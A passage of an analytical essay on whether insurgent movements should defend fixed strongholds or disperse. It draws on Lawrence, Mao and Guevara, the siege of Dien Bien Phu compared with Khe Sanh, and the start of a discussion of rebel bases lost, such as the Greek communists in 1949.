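# Fortified strongholds and dispersed survival in guerrilla and insurgent war

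## The choice between holding ground and dispersing

In guerrilla and insurgent wars, an armed movement fights a government or a foreign army of occupation that has more soldiers, heavier weapons and a working state behind it. These wars are the most common kind today. In *Insurgency-Related Conflict*, a policy handbook from the Council on Foreign Relations, Quaranto cites an Uppsala Conflict Data Program count of more than twenty countries with such conflicts in 2024, and notes that many last a decade or more. A movement in this position has to decide early, and repeatedly after that, whether to pick a place and defend it or to break into small bands, hide, and give up any place the enemy comes for.

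A movement that holds ground can tax and recruit the people who live there, train its fighters, and, if it runs courts and schools, claim to be a government already. But a regular army with artillery and aircraft can always find a town, even though it often cannot find guerrillas, so a movement that decides to hold a town has to fight where its opponent is strongest. A dispersed force avoids that fight, but it collects less money, coordinates badly, and cannot stop the incumbent (the government or occupier it is fighting) from governing most of the country most of the time.

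### Terms

The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) defines an insurgency as a protracted political and military struggle to undermine or displace a government or occupying power, and to control some or all of a territory's resources, using irregular forces and illegal political organisations. Insurgents differ from purely terrorist groups in that they want to control people or territory. Guerrilla warfare is a narrower term for a way of fighting in which small, lightly armed, mobile groups harass a stronger opponent without seeking a decisive battle. Stoker (2019), in *A Typology of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency*, warns against inferring a movement's aims from its methods, because rebels who fight as guerrillas may want the whole country or something much smaller.

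A stronghold is a fixed place that a force has chosen to defend, such as a fortified camp, a mountain base or a city. Dispersal means splitting a force into small, hidden, largely self-reliant units that avoid holding ground. Concentration means bringing those units together into an army that can take and keep ground. A safe haven, which some studies call a sanctuary, is an area where the movement's enemies cannot intervene with enough force to disrupt it. It need not be a stronghold, since a camp can be a safe haven simply because it lies across a border that the incumbent dare not cross. A fortified city is not a safe haven if bombers can reach it.

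Most of the argument depends on the difference between survival and power. A movement survives as long as it is organised and able to act, whatever it has achieved. It has power when it governs what it set out to govern, or has won its main demands. Ruling a region therefore counts as power for a separatist movement whose home it is, but not for a revolutionary movement that wanted the capital.

An insurgency can survive for a very long time without gaining power. According to the US Government guide, many linger for years or decades as low-level nuisances. Fighting becomes a way of life that gives members status, a sense of purpose and an income from crime. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the group still has political aims, and it may have stopped trying to gain power.

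### Lawrence's army without a target

T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who worked with the Arab forces in their revolt against Ottoman Turkey during the First World War, made the purest case for dispersal. In *The Evolution of a Revolt*, he described how a mistake led him to it. When the Turks were preparing to march from Medina on Mecca, he judged that tribesmen posted in a belt of steep hills could block the road indefinitely, but the Turks broke through in twenty-four hours. He concluded that irregular troops are as unable to defend a point or a line as they are to attack one. So in January 1917 the Arabs turned away from Mecca and marched two hundred miles north to Wejh, on the coast, where they could threaten the railway that supplied Medina. The Turks went back to Medina, entrenched half their force around the city and spread the other half along the railway.

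Lying ill in a tent soon afterwards, Lawrence tried to work out why the move made sense. He considered what would happen if the Arabs were less an army than an idea, "a thing invulnerable, intangible", with no front line or rear, spreading through the country like a gas. A regular soldier would have nothing to aim at and would control only the ground he sat on. To hold down the whole country, the Turks would need a fortified post every four square miles, with at least twenty men in each. Over the 140,000 square miles Lawrence had in mind, this comes to 35,000 posts and 700,000 men. His own rougher total was 600,000, and the Turks had far fewer men than either figure.

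Lawrence's tactics followed from this calculation. Camel parties carrying six weeks' food came out of the desert, blew up empty stretches of rail and left before the garrisons could respond. Lawrence did not want Medina to fall, because the Turks inside were harmless there and were eating their own transport animals. As prisoners, they would have needed food and guards. He wrote that many Turkish soldiers on that front never had a chance to fire a shot.

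Lawrence's army still needed somewhere to come back to. He held that a rebellion must have an "unassailable base", free even from the fear of attack, and he counted the Red Sea ports, the desert and the minds of converts as his. The first two were safe havens in the sense given above, and the British fleet had fed and watered the Arabs on the march to Wejh. Lawrence hoped to win the war without battles, but General Allenby's regular army shattered the main Turkish force in Palestine and finished the war before that theory could be fully tested. "We did not prove it, because the war stopped," Lawrence wrote. The revolt is good evidence that a dispersed force can last and can tie down a larger one, but it doesn't show whether such a force can win the war on its own.

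The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, whose followers' faith in decisive battle Lawrence was disputing, had considered the same possibility a century earlier. In *Arming the Nation*, a chapter of *On War*, he compared popular resistance to evaporation. It works over a surface, so it does most harm to an army that has spread itself out, and it takes time. Resistance this scattered is poorly suited to large attacks that need concentrated action. Clausewitz thought it could expel an invader unaided only in a country larger than any in Europe except Russia, or against an army far too small for the area, which he believed never happened. Lawrence's arithmetic is in effect an argument that the Turkish army in Arabia was that small. Everywhere else, Clausewitz expected armed civilians to fight alongside a regular army under a single plan.

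### Mao's stages and base areas

Mao Zedong wrote his main texts on guerrilla war in 1938, when Japan had occupied much of northern and eastern China and his Communist forces were fighting behind Japanese lines. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he compared the guerrilla commander to a fisherman, who must be able to cast his net wide and draw it in tight. He wrote that units should scatter to harass a thinly spread enemy, escape encirclement, or organise villagers over a wide area, though the commander should still keep a fairly large part of the force together. They should mass to destroy an attacking column. Mao thought pure defence and retreat might preserve guerrillas for a while, but he called them "quite useless for destroying the enemy".

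Mao criticised commanders who thought they could do without territory. He said that none of the many peasant wars fought by "roving rebels" in Chinese history had succeeded. A guerrilla force behind enemy lines has no rear, so it has to make one. Mao called this a base area, a region where the movement has built up armed units, beaten the enemy in the field and organised the population under its own local government. Mountains were the best terrain for a base. On the plains, a base might have to move about, or might last only as long as the tall summer crops gave cover.

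Mao wanted commanders to defend a base area more flexibly than a stronghold, by ambushing the advancing columns one at a time. On the plains, he was willing to let the large formations leave for the mountains and return once the enemy's main force had gone. But he did not want commanders to abandon a base until repeated attempts to break the attack had failed.

In *On Protracted War*, lectures from the same year and collection, Mao divided the war against Japan into three stages. Mobile warfare here means regular formations manoeuvring over long distances, and positional warfare means attacking or defending fixed lines.

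| Stage | What each side is doing | Main form of fighting | Supporting forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic defensive | Japan attacks, China gives ground | Mobile | Guerrilla and positional |
| Stalemate | Japan garrisons what it has taken, China prepares | Guerrilla | Mobile |
| Counter-offensive | China recovers territory, Japan retreats | Mobile, with positional attack growing in importance | Guerrilla |

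In Mao's account, guerrilla war is the main form of fighting only in the middle stage. He expected China to have a large regular army throughout the war, but still thought China's own strength would not be enough in the last stage without foreign support and changes inside Japan. He had been blunter in *On Guerrilla Warfare* (1937), where he wrote that guerrilla strategy "must be auxiliary to fundamental orthodox methods".

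Mao also wanted small local guerrilla units to merge gradually into larger ones with proper staffs, a supply system, a medical service and uniform discipline. He expected resistance from local commanders who were used to acting on their own. Other small bands would keep operating around the new main force and supply it with recruits. Mao had a huge country to operate in and an allied army to support him, so his plan does not fully apply to a movement that begins with a few dozen people.

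### Guevara's small band

Che Guevara, an Argentine commander under Fidel Castro in the Cuban revolution, did have such a movement in mind. In *Guerrilla Warfare*, Guevara (1961) drew three lessons from Cuba: popular forces can beat an army, revolutionaries in poor countries should fight in the countryside, and they need not wait until all the conditions for revolution exist, because the insurrection can create them. The theory takes its name from *foco*, the Spanish word for the nucleus of fighters that starts the insurrection.

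He qualified the third lesson. The first centre could not establish itself without a "necessary minimum", and he ruled out starting a guerrilla war against any government that had come to power through some form of popular vote, "fraudulent or not", and kept up an appearance of legality. Bandits, he pointed out, have nearly everything guerrillas have, including courage and knowledge of the ground, but they lack popular support, and the authorities hunt them down.

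Guevara's advice for the early days was much like Lawrence's. The guerrilla's first task is to avoid destruction, and Guevara (1963), in the article *Guerrilla warfare*, which has the same title as his book, named constant mobility, constant vigilance and constant distrust as the conditions of survival. They differed on what came next. In Guevara's account, as a band grows, one of its commanders leads some of the fighters away to open another zone. Eventually the columns run out of room, join into a solid front and fight as a regular army. If they never do, the guerrillas may spread and inflict losses, but the enemy's military potential remains intact. "Triumph will always be the product of a regular army," he wrote in the book. The article also warned against letting the armed camp become a mere refuge for fugitives.

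Mao and Guevara, two of the best-known advocates of guerrilla war, had good reason to promote it. Mao was trying to keep a country committed to a long war, and Guevara generalised from a single victory to predict revolution across a continent. Yet both wrote that guerrilla war had to grow into something else before it could win, and their enthusiasm makes that reservation more telling.

### Control by degrees

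Movements can usually choose something between holding a front line and holding no territory. Mao divided occupied China into bases the guerrillas governed, areas the Japanese held firmly, such as the big cities, and contested zones between them. In a contested zone, the guerrillas were in charge while they were present, and the Japanese-backed administration took over when they left. A contested zone could become a base, then revert after a defeat. Villages in such zones may deal with government officials during the day and rebel tax collectors at night.

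Taxes are a good measure of how far insurgents rule areas they don't openly hold. Stoker reports that between March and May 1963 the Communists were collecting taxes in 42 of South Vietnam's 45 provinces, while the South Vietnamese government was still in Saigon. The US Government guide lists other arrangements short of open control: shadow governments that mirror the state's offices, "no-go" areas where only large formations of troops can operate, and refuges across a border. Quaranto observes that insurgents have also moved into cities, where dense populations and complicated terrain offer cover.

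A movement can govern people while keeping its fighters dispersed, and a camp in a remote valley does not by itself mean that the movement is defending a stronghold. Whether it is holding ground becomes clear when a superior force arrives and the movement either stays to fight or leaves.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to test is that dispersal helps movements survive but seldom brings them power. The part about survival would be doubtful if incumbents destroyed dispersed movements about as often and as quickly as those that defended a place. Guevara's example of bandits illustrates that scattering gives no protection by itself.

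The claim about power would be wrong if many movements had won while still dispersed, without first building an army that could take and hold ground. The US Government guide mentions insurgents who hope to win this way, through a popular uprising, foreign intervention, or a war so long that the government would rather negotiate. Occupiers seem the most likely to give way, because they can go home. Stoker notes that the French eventually destroyed most of the insurgent force in Algeria and still did not win, partly because the rebels had sanctuary and support abroad. If wars like that one are common, the claim holds at most for wars against governments fighting in their own country.

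Almost any winning movement has something like an army by the day it enters the capital, so scoring a case requires establishing whether that army existed before the incumbent began to collapse. It is harder to establish whether dispersal causes defeat. Movements usually disperse because they are weak, and weak movements would often lose whatever they did. Dispersed movements would therefore have a low rate of victory even if dispersal did not hurt their chances, so win rates are not enough evidence without some account of how dispersal itself hinders victory.

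## Dien Bien Phu and what each side learned from it

In spring 1954 the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement fighting to end French rule in Vietnam, besieged a fortified French army camp at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the country's north-western mountains. After eight weeks of attacks they captured almost everyone still alive in it. The battle shows how a fortified position falls even when its defenders have tanks, aircraft and professional soldiers, which insurgents defending a town or a mountain usually lack. It doesn't show how well insurgents defend such a position, because here they were the attackers.

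### A fortified base supplied by air

General Henri Navarre took command of French forces in Indochina in May 1953, in the seventh year of the war. He had about 189,000 men, but *The Battle of Dien Bien Phu* (Shull, 1999), a US Army War College study, estimates that at least 100,000 of them were guarding towns, bases and districts. The French prime minister had told Navarre to improve the military position enough to negotiate an honourable settlement, and promised him only ten more battalions.

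One of Navarre's problems was Laos, a neighbouring kingdom under French protection, which the Viet Minh had invaded that spring. He had too few troops to man a defensive line, and the terrain ruled out a war of movement. His chief strategist proposed what he called a "hedgehog". Paratroops would seize a position near the Viet Minh's supply routes into Laos, build a fortified camp around an airstrip, and rely on supplies flown in. The Viet Minh would then have to give up the routes or attack the camp with massed infantry, which French guns and aircraft could destroy.

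The French had already held a camp of this kind at Na San, also in the north-west. In late 1952 Vo Nguyen Giap, the Viet Minh's commander-in-chief, attacked it head-on before his troops were ready, and the garrison beat them back and inflicted heavy losses. In August 1953 the French flew the garrison out safely. Shull thinks this probably helped convince Navarre that he could put an airborne force into Viet Minh territory and get it back out.

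But Na San had been easier to hold. The French occupied most of the high ground there and had much stronger artillery than the Viet Minh, and anti-aircraft fire never cut their air supply. Holding Na San also had not kept the Viet Minh out of Laos, which was what Navarre now wanted Dien Bien Phu to do. Giap (1964) recalled in *Dien Bien Phu*, his history of the campaign, that after taking losses at Na San he left it alone and backed an offensive into Upper Laos instead.

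The new plan rested on several guesses about the enemy. Navarre expected to face a single division, because he thought the Viet Minh could not feed more men so far from their bases and that French aircraft would break up their convoys. His intelligence staff assured him that the Viet Minh could not bring up much artillery or many shells. The French expected to spot the few guns that might arrive as soon as they fired, and then destroy them. The garrison's artillery commander, Colonel Charles Piroth, was so confident of this that, according to Shull, the French did not dig in their own guns. Several senior officers, including the head of the air transport fleet, objected before the operation began. General René Cogny, who commanded in the north, warned of another Na San under worse conditions.

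The sort of battle Navarre wanted is unclear. Shull describes a base for mobile operations that would block the way to Laos, disrupt the local rice harvest and opium trade, and encourage Tai tribesmen who disliked the Viet Minh. He also cites the historian Jules Roy's view that Navarre hoped to lure the enemy into a set-piece battle. The government in Paris gave Navarre little guidance. According to Chemins de mémoire's *Indochine 1954*, a page on a French government history site, he asked what he should do if Laos came under threat and got no answer. On 13 November a committee in Paris decided that he was not responsible for defending it. The decision reached him on 4 December, two weeks after the landing and one day after he had ordered the garrison to hold Dien Bien Phu at all costs.

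### The landing and the cancelled assault

The first paratroops jumped on 20 November 1953, and by the end of the month six battalions held the valley. It is about 18 kilometres long and six to eight wide, and the French did not secure the wooded hills around it. Giap counted 49 strongpoints in the finished camp. Nearly two-thirds of the garrison was in the centre, around the headquarters and the main airstrip. Three outlying positions, which the French called Béatrice, Gabrielle and Anne-Marie, covered the northern approaches. A fourth, Isabelle, lay six kilometres to the south beside a reserve airstrip.

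The overland route out closed within weeks. On 9 December, 2,100 men set out for Dien Bien Phu from Lai Chau, a garrison to the north that the French were abandoning, and only 185 arrived. By then, according to Shull, the Viet Minh force in the area was growing from one regiment to almost three divisions. Navarre had planned to use Dien Bien Phu as a base for raids, but his troops could no longer move far beyond the perimeter.

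Giap first planned to overrun the camp within three nights and two days. His troops would drive into it from several directions, cut it into pieces and finish off the garrison. He set the attack for five in the afternoon on 25 January 1954. UQAM's historical dictionary entry *Điện Biên Phủ, Cancellation of First Attack* reports that the French captured a Viet Minh soldier on 24 January and learned the time. The Viet Minh learned of this from intercepted French radio messages, so Giap postponed the attack by a day. During that extra day, he called off the whole plan.

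The entry lists the reasons Giap later gave. His army had never attacked a position so large or supported by so many battalions, tanks and aircraft, and it had already failed at Na San. His gunners had never coordinated their fire on this scale, and one artillery regiment's commander had recently admitted that he did not know how to use his guns. The infantry had never attacked in waves in daylight over a long period. Some of the artillery had not arrived, and the French had strengthened their defences in the meantime. Ho Chi Minh, the movement's leader, had told Giap that he must not lose, and the party leadership had ordered him to wait if he doubted that victory would be complete.

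Giap's Chinese advisers and part of his staff urged him to go ahead with the quick attack, because everyone was in place and cancelling might demoralise the soldiers and tens of thousands of exhausted porters. The senior adviser, Wei Guoqing, eventually agreed to cancel it. Gill, in *Strategy of the Vietnamese Liberation*, interprets Giap's explanation as resting mainly on the troops' inexperience. A quick attack might have led to fewer deaths, but it might also have failed altogether. In a memoir excerpted by UIT, a Vietnamese university, Giap called the cancellation the most difficult decision of his life as a commander.

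He replaced the quick assault with a plan to "strike surely and advance cautiously". His troops would take the outer positions one or a few at a time, with overwhelming numbers at each, then tighten the ring and cut the air supply before launching a general attack. He knew that a longer campaign would wear his men out and run into the rainy season. Supply would also become his own hardest problem, since the front was more than 400 kilometres from his rear.

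### Guns, roads and trenches

Soldiers had just spent seven days and nights dragging the guns into position by hand. They now hauled them back out and cut five new roads through the hills so that trucks could return them. Engineers had already turned nearly 100 kilometres of mule track, crossed by almost a hundred streams, into a road that motor vehicles could use. Trucks drove along it at night without lights, and tens of thousands of bicycles and wheelbarrows carried food and ammunition. By Giap's count, civilian porters worked more than three million days.

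Giap credited this effort to popular enthusiasm and party leadership, but he also depended heavily on China, which had supplied advisers, ammunition and up to 48 American-made 105 mm howitzers taken from the defeated Nationalists. A peasant movement could not have fought this battle without foreign artillery, even with willing porters.

Once the guns were back in the hills, the Viet Minh put them in chambers cut deep into the slopes and roofed to withstand French shells. Crews pulled a gun forward, fired a few rounds and pulled it back under cover, while dummy positions drew French fire. Each crew aimed at targets it could see. Professional gunners thought this method inferior to massed fire from behind the hills, but it needed much less training and communication, which partly solved the problem that had worried Giap in January. The infantry dug nearly 100 kilometres of trenches to approach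 the French positions across the valley floor without exposing themselves to artillery.

### The siege from March to May

The assault began on the evening of 13 March with Béatrice, which a Foreign Legion battalion was defending. Shells killed the battalion's commander and the officer in charge of the whole central sector within minutes of each other. Viet Minh infantry captured the position soon after one in the morning. Gabrielle fell on 15 March, after Viet Minh artillery had stopped most of a French counter-attack. Piroth, who had failed to silence the guns, killed himself with a grenade. On 17 March most of the Tai soldiers at Anne-Marie, the last of the three northern outposts, deserted or changed sides, and the French gave it up.

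Shellfire closed the main airstrip on the first afternoon, and normal flights never resumed. Some ambulance aircraft landed over the next two weeks, but supplies and reinforcements had to come by parachute. Losses to anti-aircraft fire were so heavy that on 27 March the head of air transport ordered pilots to drop supplies from at least 2,000 metres.

On 30 March the Viet Minh attacked the hills east of the headquarters. Some of the hills changed hands several times over the next fortnight, and the attackers suffered badly too. On 5 April French guns and aircraft caught a Viet Minh regiment in the open and inflicted heavy losses. Giap stopped the massed assaults and went back to digging. Later that month the French intercepted radio messages about whole Viet Minh units refusing orders to attack.

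The Viet Minh used trenches to gain ground that they had failed to take by assault. By mid-April their trenches almost surrounded Huguette 6, a strongpoint near the airstrip, and the French were fighting their way out to it at night with water and ammunition. After three such sorties, the French abandoned the post because of the casualties. Its neighbour, Huguette 1, fell on 22 April. The Viet Minh then controlled more than nine-tenths of the airfield, which left very little space for parachutes to land safely.

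The final attacks began on 1 May. On the night of 6 May the Viet Minh exploded a mine under Eliane 2, the last important hill in the east, and took it within hours. According to an account on HistoryNet written ten years later, most of the French guns were silent the next morning, the monsoon had stopped most supply drops, and men who had lived largely on instant coffee and cigarettes stood in flooded trenches. More than 25,000 Viet Minh soldiers attacked on 7 May, and the central camp had surrendered by evening. Of roughly 1,700 men at Isabelle, about 70 escaped to Laos.

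The sources disagree about many of the figures, and most widely about Viet Minh losses.

| | French side | Viet Minh |
|---|---|---|
| Troops on 13 March | About 10,800 | About 49,500 combat troops and 15,000 in support |
| Troops in all | Nearly 16,000 with reinforcements; Giap gives 16,200 | Perhaps 80,000 by May, including support |
| Heavy guns | Far fewer | Four times the French number by one count, six times by Shull's |
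| Supply | Before the siege, 200–300 tons a day landed and 100–150 tons dropped, by Giap's figures | Over three million porter-days, by Giap's figures |
| Dead | About 1,600 recorded by 5 May; higher estimates reach 2,300 killed in action | About 8,000 by Western estimates |
| Wounded | 4,436 among the prisoners | About 15,000 by Western estimates |
| Missing or captured | 1,606 missing by 5 May; 11,721 captured | No reliable figure |
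| Official total | | 13,930 casualties |

The two sides' casualty figures differed from the first night. The French thought the attack on Béatrice had killed 600 Viet Minh soldiers and wounded 1,200, while the Viet Minh reported 193 dead and 137 wounded. Each side had reasons to skew the count. Even by the lowest figures, the Viet Minh lost more men in the fighting than the French did, but many French prisoners then died in captivity. Only 3,290 came home four months later, and nobody knows what happened to about 3,000 Vietnamese who had fought for France.

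### How each loss made the next one easier

Giap saw before the battle that the camp was vulnerable because it was far from every French base and everything had to come by air. He expected that once the Viet Minh blocked that route, the garrison would lose strength and initiative and find it very difficult to withdraw.

By his tonnage figures, aircraft that landed brought in about two-thirds of the supplies, and shelling ended those landings almost at once. The loss of the northern outposts then let the Viet Minh move anti-aircraft guns closer. Pilots flew higher to avoid them, so more parachutes drifted into enemy lines. The garrison received less ammunition and too few new men to replace its casualties, which left it less able to counter-attack. As it lost more ground, the drop zone shrank, and a larger share of each delivery missed.

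The garrison could still win individual fights. On 28 March a sortie destroyed seventeen anti-aircraft machine guns, by the French count, and caused about 350 Viet Minh casualties. The French had 20 dead and 97 wounded. With a working airstrip, they could have flown out the wounded, replaced them and tried again the following week. Instead the wounded stayed in the dugouts, and each fit man had more trench to defend.

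Supply does not fully explain the French defeat. The northern outposts fell before shortages could have had much effect, because the Viet Minh had far more infantry and artillery at each point. According to Shull, Viet Minh infantry outnumbered French infantry by five to one when the battle opened and ten to one at the final assault. The ratio grew partly because the Viet Minh could bring up fresh troops, while the blockade kept out most French reinforcements. Shull also cites the historian William Seymour, who considered inadequate supply the decisive factor in the defeat.

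The April crisis is better evidence, because for a few weeks both armies were close to exhaustion. Giap could stop attacking, rest his units and dig. The French could not recover during the pause, because the Viet Minh guns stayed in place and supply drops kept missing the garrison. The battle now depended on which side could keep itself supplied. A few dozen well-hidden guns had closed the French airstrip in a day, while French aircraft bombed the Viet Minh supply road day and night without closing it.

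### What the French learned

The plainest lesson was that a camp that existed for its airstrip could not work if the airstrip was also the part the enemy could most easily hit. The outposts had to keep enemy guns out of range of the airstrip, but the garrison was too small to hold the hills around the valley. Giap compared the place to a rice bowl, with his army on the rim and the French at the bottom. A larger garrison might have held more of the hills, but it would also have needed more supplies from the same airstrip.

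Navarre misread the French success at Na San and copied its layout without the conditions that had protected it. The defenders there had held the high ground, and the Viet Minh had attacked too early and had not yet learned to target the aircraft. Repeating the defence gave Giap a second chance to defeat it, and he studied his earlier failure and spent three months correcting his mistakes.

Navarre had also left himself no means of rescuing the garrison. In January and February he sent a large force to Operation Atlante, an offensive on the central coast that Shull calls a gross strategic mistake. Viet Minh attacks in Laos and the Central Highlands drew away more of his reserves. By the Viet Minh's count, the mobile force he had assembled in the Red River delta, around Hanoi, fell from 44 battalions to 20. A small relief operation from Laos at the end of April failed.

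The French high command acted on this lesson in June, when it ordered its troops to give up isolated positions. Under that order, Mobile Group 100 had to leave An Khe, in the Central Highlands, and travel about 50 miles by road to Pleiku. The Viet Minh ambushed it repeatedly and inflicted heavy losses. By then, leaving a stronghold was about as dangerous as staying, so a commander who plans to rely on withdrawal has to leave before the enemy controls the road.

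### What the Viet Minh learned about concentration

Giap had learned the danger of massing his troops too early from his defeat at Vinh Yen, north-west of Hanoi, in January 1951. He sent about 22,000 men against 9,000 French troops at the edge of the Red River delta, in open country close to French airfields and roads. General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, then the French commander, rushed in reserves, and his aircraft dropped napalm on the massed infantry. The Viet Minh withdrew after four days.

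Western estimates of Viet Minh losses there start at 6,000 dead and 8,000 wounded. That would be well over half the force, which is hard to believe of an army that attacked the delta again in March. The Viet Minh admitted to 815 dead or missing and 2,048 wounded, or about 13 per cent of the force. Even these were heavy losses for an attack that captured nothing. The March attack, at Mao Khe, also failed, as did a larger one along the Day River in May and June. Giap had more men in all of these battles but could not stop the French from reinforcing.

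Dien Bien Phu removed that French advantage. The nearest large French bases were hundreds of kilometres away, and the attacks elsewhere kept Navarre's reserves busy. Giap described the occupier as caught in a contradiction. If the French spread out to hold territory, each post was weak, but if they massed to fight, they left territory unguarded. His own rule was to strike only when success was certain, and to put destroying enemy units ahead of defending or capturing ground. He thought a force that tried to protect every district it had freed would wear itself out and lose them anyway.

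Giap had built up his army gradually. In the late 1940s he split some of his regular troops into independent companies, which worked among villagers behind French lines, and trained other battalions for larger raids. His campaigns between 1948 and early 1950 ranged in size from three or four battalions to nine. At the start of 1954 his men had still never captured a post held by more than about one battalion, so he planned Dien Bien Phu as a series of attacks of roughly that size. Like Mao, he kept large-scale positional attacks for the end of a war, when his army had built up the ability to concentrate its forces. He could still have failed without enough preparation. The troops he withdrew in January 1954 were the same ones who won in May, after seven more weeks to prepare the attack properly.

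Diplomacy gave the Viet Minh a reason to risk attacking Dien Bien Phu that winter. In November 1953 the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, had said publicly that he would accept any honourable solution. Shull argues that the Viet Minh now knew France was fighting for a better bargaining position, and had an incentive to win a major victory before talks began. But UQAM notes that a defeat would have been disastrous for the Viet Minh's diplomacy on 25 January 1954, the day set for the first assault, because the great powers' foreign ministers were meeting in Berlin that day. The ministers agreed to discuss Indochina at Geneva in the spring, and those talks opened on 8 May, the day after the camp fell.

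France could have continued militarily, since the garrison made up less than a tenth of Navarre's 189,000 men. But Laniel's government fell in June, and the Geneva agreements of July gave the Viet Minh the country north of the 17th parallel and promised nationwide elections by July 1956. The movement gained about half the country it had set out to govern, and it gained the rest only after another long war. The defeat had this effect because French voters were tired of the war and their army could go home. A government defending its own capital might have lost the same number of men and fought on.

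### Why Khe Sanh held

Fourteen years later the North Vietnamese army, which had grown out of the Viet Minh, surrounded Khe Sanh, another remote base with an airstrip, near the Laotian border in the north of South Vietnam. About 6,000 US Marines held the base during the siege, which began on 21 January 1968 and lasted 77 days. Journalists immediately thought of Dien Bien Phu. That February the London weekly *The Spectator* reprinted passages from one of Giap's books as *The strategy of General Giap* (1968), and its editors told readers that he had taken personal command of the offensive.

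The base survived even though the Marines were heavily outnumbered and had no safe runway. By one count, 17,200 North Vietnamese troops surrounded it and another 16,900 blocked the road to the coast. Together they outnumbered the Marines by nearly six to one, about the same as the opening ratio at Dien Bien Phu. Shellfire destroyed aircraft on the ground, and in February the largest transports stopped landing.

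Smaller aircraft still landed with supplies, larger ones dropped them by parachute or at very low altitude, and helicopters with fighter escorts supplied the Marines on the nearby hills. Holding those hills denied the North Vietnamese the best places to watch and shell the airstrip. American aircraft dropped about 100,000 tons of bombs around the base, so the besiegers risked very heavy losses if they massed or pushed their trenches forward. Heavy guns at other American bases could also reach the area. The French had nothing comparable in 1954.

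Khe Sanh was also close to help, 63 kilometres by road from a large American base at Dong Ha. In April a relief force of about 20,000 men advanced along that road and ended the siege. The North Vietnamese had closed the road to supply convoys months before the siege began, so the base already depended on aircraft. But they never closed the air route, and they could not hold the road against the relief force.

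Historians still argue about how much North Vietnam wanted to capture Khe Sanh. Ten days into the siege, Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and the siege may have been partly a way to draw American troops away from them. If so, the base's survival is weaker evidence that a stronghold can withstand a siege, because the attackers may have held back. The Americans abandoned the base in July 1968, and the North Vietnamese took over the area. Like Na San, Khe Sanh withstood attack but did not secure the country around it.

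### When a fixed position is fatal

A surrounded position has a good chance if its defenders can keep one supply route open, or if a friendly army can break through before stocks run out. High ground matters mainly because the side that holds it can control that route with its guns. Outside firepower matters because it stops the besieger from closing in. Thick walls and brave troops give the defenders time to secure a route or be relieved. At Dien Bien Phu they held out for eight weeks, but had no secure route and no relief force arrived.

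A garrison is in the most danger when it depends on a single route within reach of enemy guns, has no friendly army close enough to help, and has no safe way to leave. The besieger must also be able to supply a larger force for longer, which is why the Viet Minh's road mattered as much as their howitzers. If they had run out of rice in April, the camp might have survived.

Na San and Khe Sanh held because large air forces supplied them and, at Khe Sanh, because a relief army was near. Insurgents rarely have either. When they defend a place, the incumbent usually has the aircraft, heavier guns and more money, so they start in a worse position than the French did in 1954. They may still hold out if the incumbent cannot supply a siege in remote country, or if they have an open route across a friendly border behind them.

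## Rebel bases and cities that were defended and lost

The Greek communists, the Tamil Tigers, the Chechens and Islamic State all chose at some point to defend a base or a city, and all lost it. The Chechens retook their capital a year and a half later, but the Tigers lost their territory, their army and their leader within five months. These groups chose to defend even though rebel commanders usually know that no air force or relief army will save them if they defend a town, and many have done well for years by refusing such fights.

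### Why leaders choose to stay

In *Insurgency Decision-making under Conditions of Risk*, Harris (2012) looked for an answer in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The two psychologists found that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one experiment, 80 per cent of subjects preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of winning 4,000. When the sums became losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble, which offered a one-in-five chance of losing nothing but an average loss of 3,200, over a certain loss of 3,000.

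A rebel leader who withdraws from a town as an army closes in is certain to lose it. Harris argues that the Tamil Tigers at Kilinochchi and the Chechens at Grozny gave too little weight to the high probability of defeat when they stayed to fight. They risked heavier casualties, and possibly losing the whole war, for a chance to turn the war around.

In a 2015 article, Harris widened the comparison to four organisations that defended "operational hubs", territory they thought worth fighting for. The four appear from his notes to be the Tigers, the Chechens, UNITA in Angola and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, though the notes also discuss Greece. He concludes that insurgents often give more weight to a place's usefulness than to their chance of holding it.

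A commander who judges the odds correctly may still fight for a valuable place, so that conclusion doesn't require a psychological bias. Suppose he values holding the town at 100, leaving in good order at 30, and fighting and losing at 10. Defending is the better choice if his chance of success is above 22 per cent. If defeat would destroy his whole force, so that losing is worth 0, he needs a chance of at least 30 per cent. If most of his fighters could escape at the end, so that losing is worth 25, he needs only about 7 per cent.

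A lost battle does not prove that the decision to fight was foolish. To show that fear of loss distorted the decision, a historian would have to know what the leaders thought their chances were, and insurgents seldom record this. Historians can more easily establish whether the leaders had a way out and how much of the movement they had committed.

### Grammos and Vitsi, 1949

The Greek communists began their war in 1946 as guerrillas. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Guerrilla War Communists Lost* (1963) describes how a band would mass against an exposed village, destroy the police station, take food and recruits, and return to the mountains. According to the party's journal in 1947, the government would need a front of 3,000 kilometres to surround the 25 mountain ranges on the mainland. For two years an army of more than 100,000 could not defeat 10,000 to 15,000 guerrillas, partly because its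 garrisons had orders not to leave their posts to help each other.

In December 1947 the Greek communists proclaimed a provisional government, but no state recognised it and it had no town to govern from. According to History Today's *The Greek Civil War Ends*, the political commissars pushed the military commander, Markos Vafiades, to seize towns near the northern border for this purpose, but he could not hold them.

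Markos wanted to keep the force in small, fast-moving bands. He thought the communists could win only if foreign communist armies invaded, and that until then the guerrillas should weaken the state. The party leader, Nikos Zachariades, saw that no foreign army was coming and concluded that the guerrillas had to become a regular army to win by themselves. Zachariades prevailed, and the party removed Markos in January 1949.

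The communists' decision to hold the mountains looked better at the time than it does now. In the summer of 1948 the Greek army drove them out of the Grammos range, on the Albanian border, but they escaped through Albania to Vitsi, a second mountain base to the north. The army attacked Vitsi that autumn and failed to take it. It reported 329 dead and 1,714 wounded, and its commando units lost half their strength before snow ended the fighting in November.

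Before returning to the mountains, the army cleared the rest of the country. In the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula, police first arrested more than 4,000 suspected sympathisers while the navy blockaded the coast. Four divisions then moved slowly south against an estimated 2,600 regular fighters and 2,500 auxiliaries. By late March 1949 about 250 were still at large, and the government had lost 56 dead. The army emptied whole villages around the strongholds so that the guerrillas could not get food or information from them. Nearly 800,000 people ended up in harsh conditions in provincial towns.

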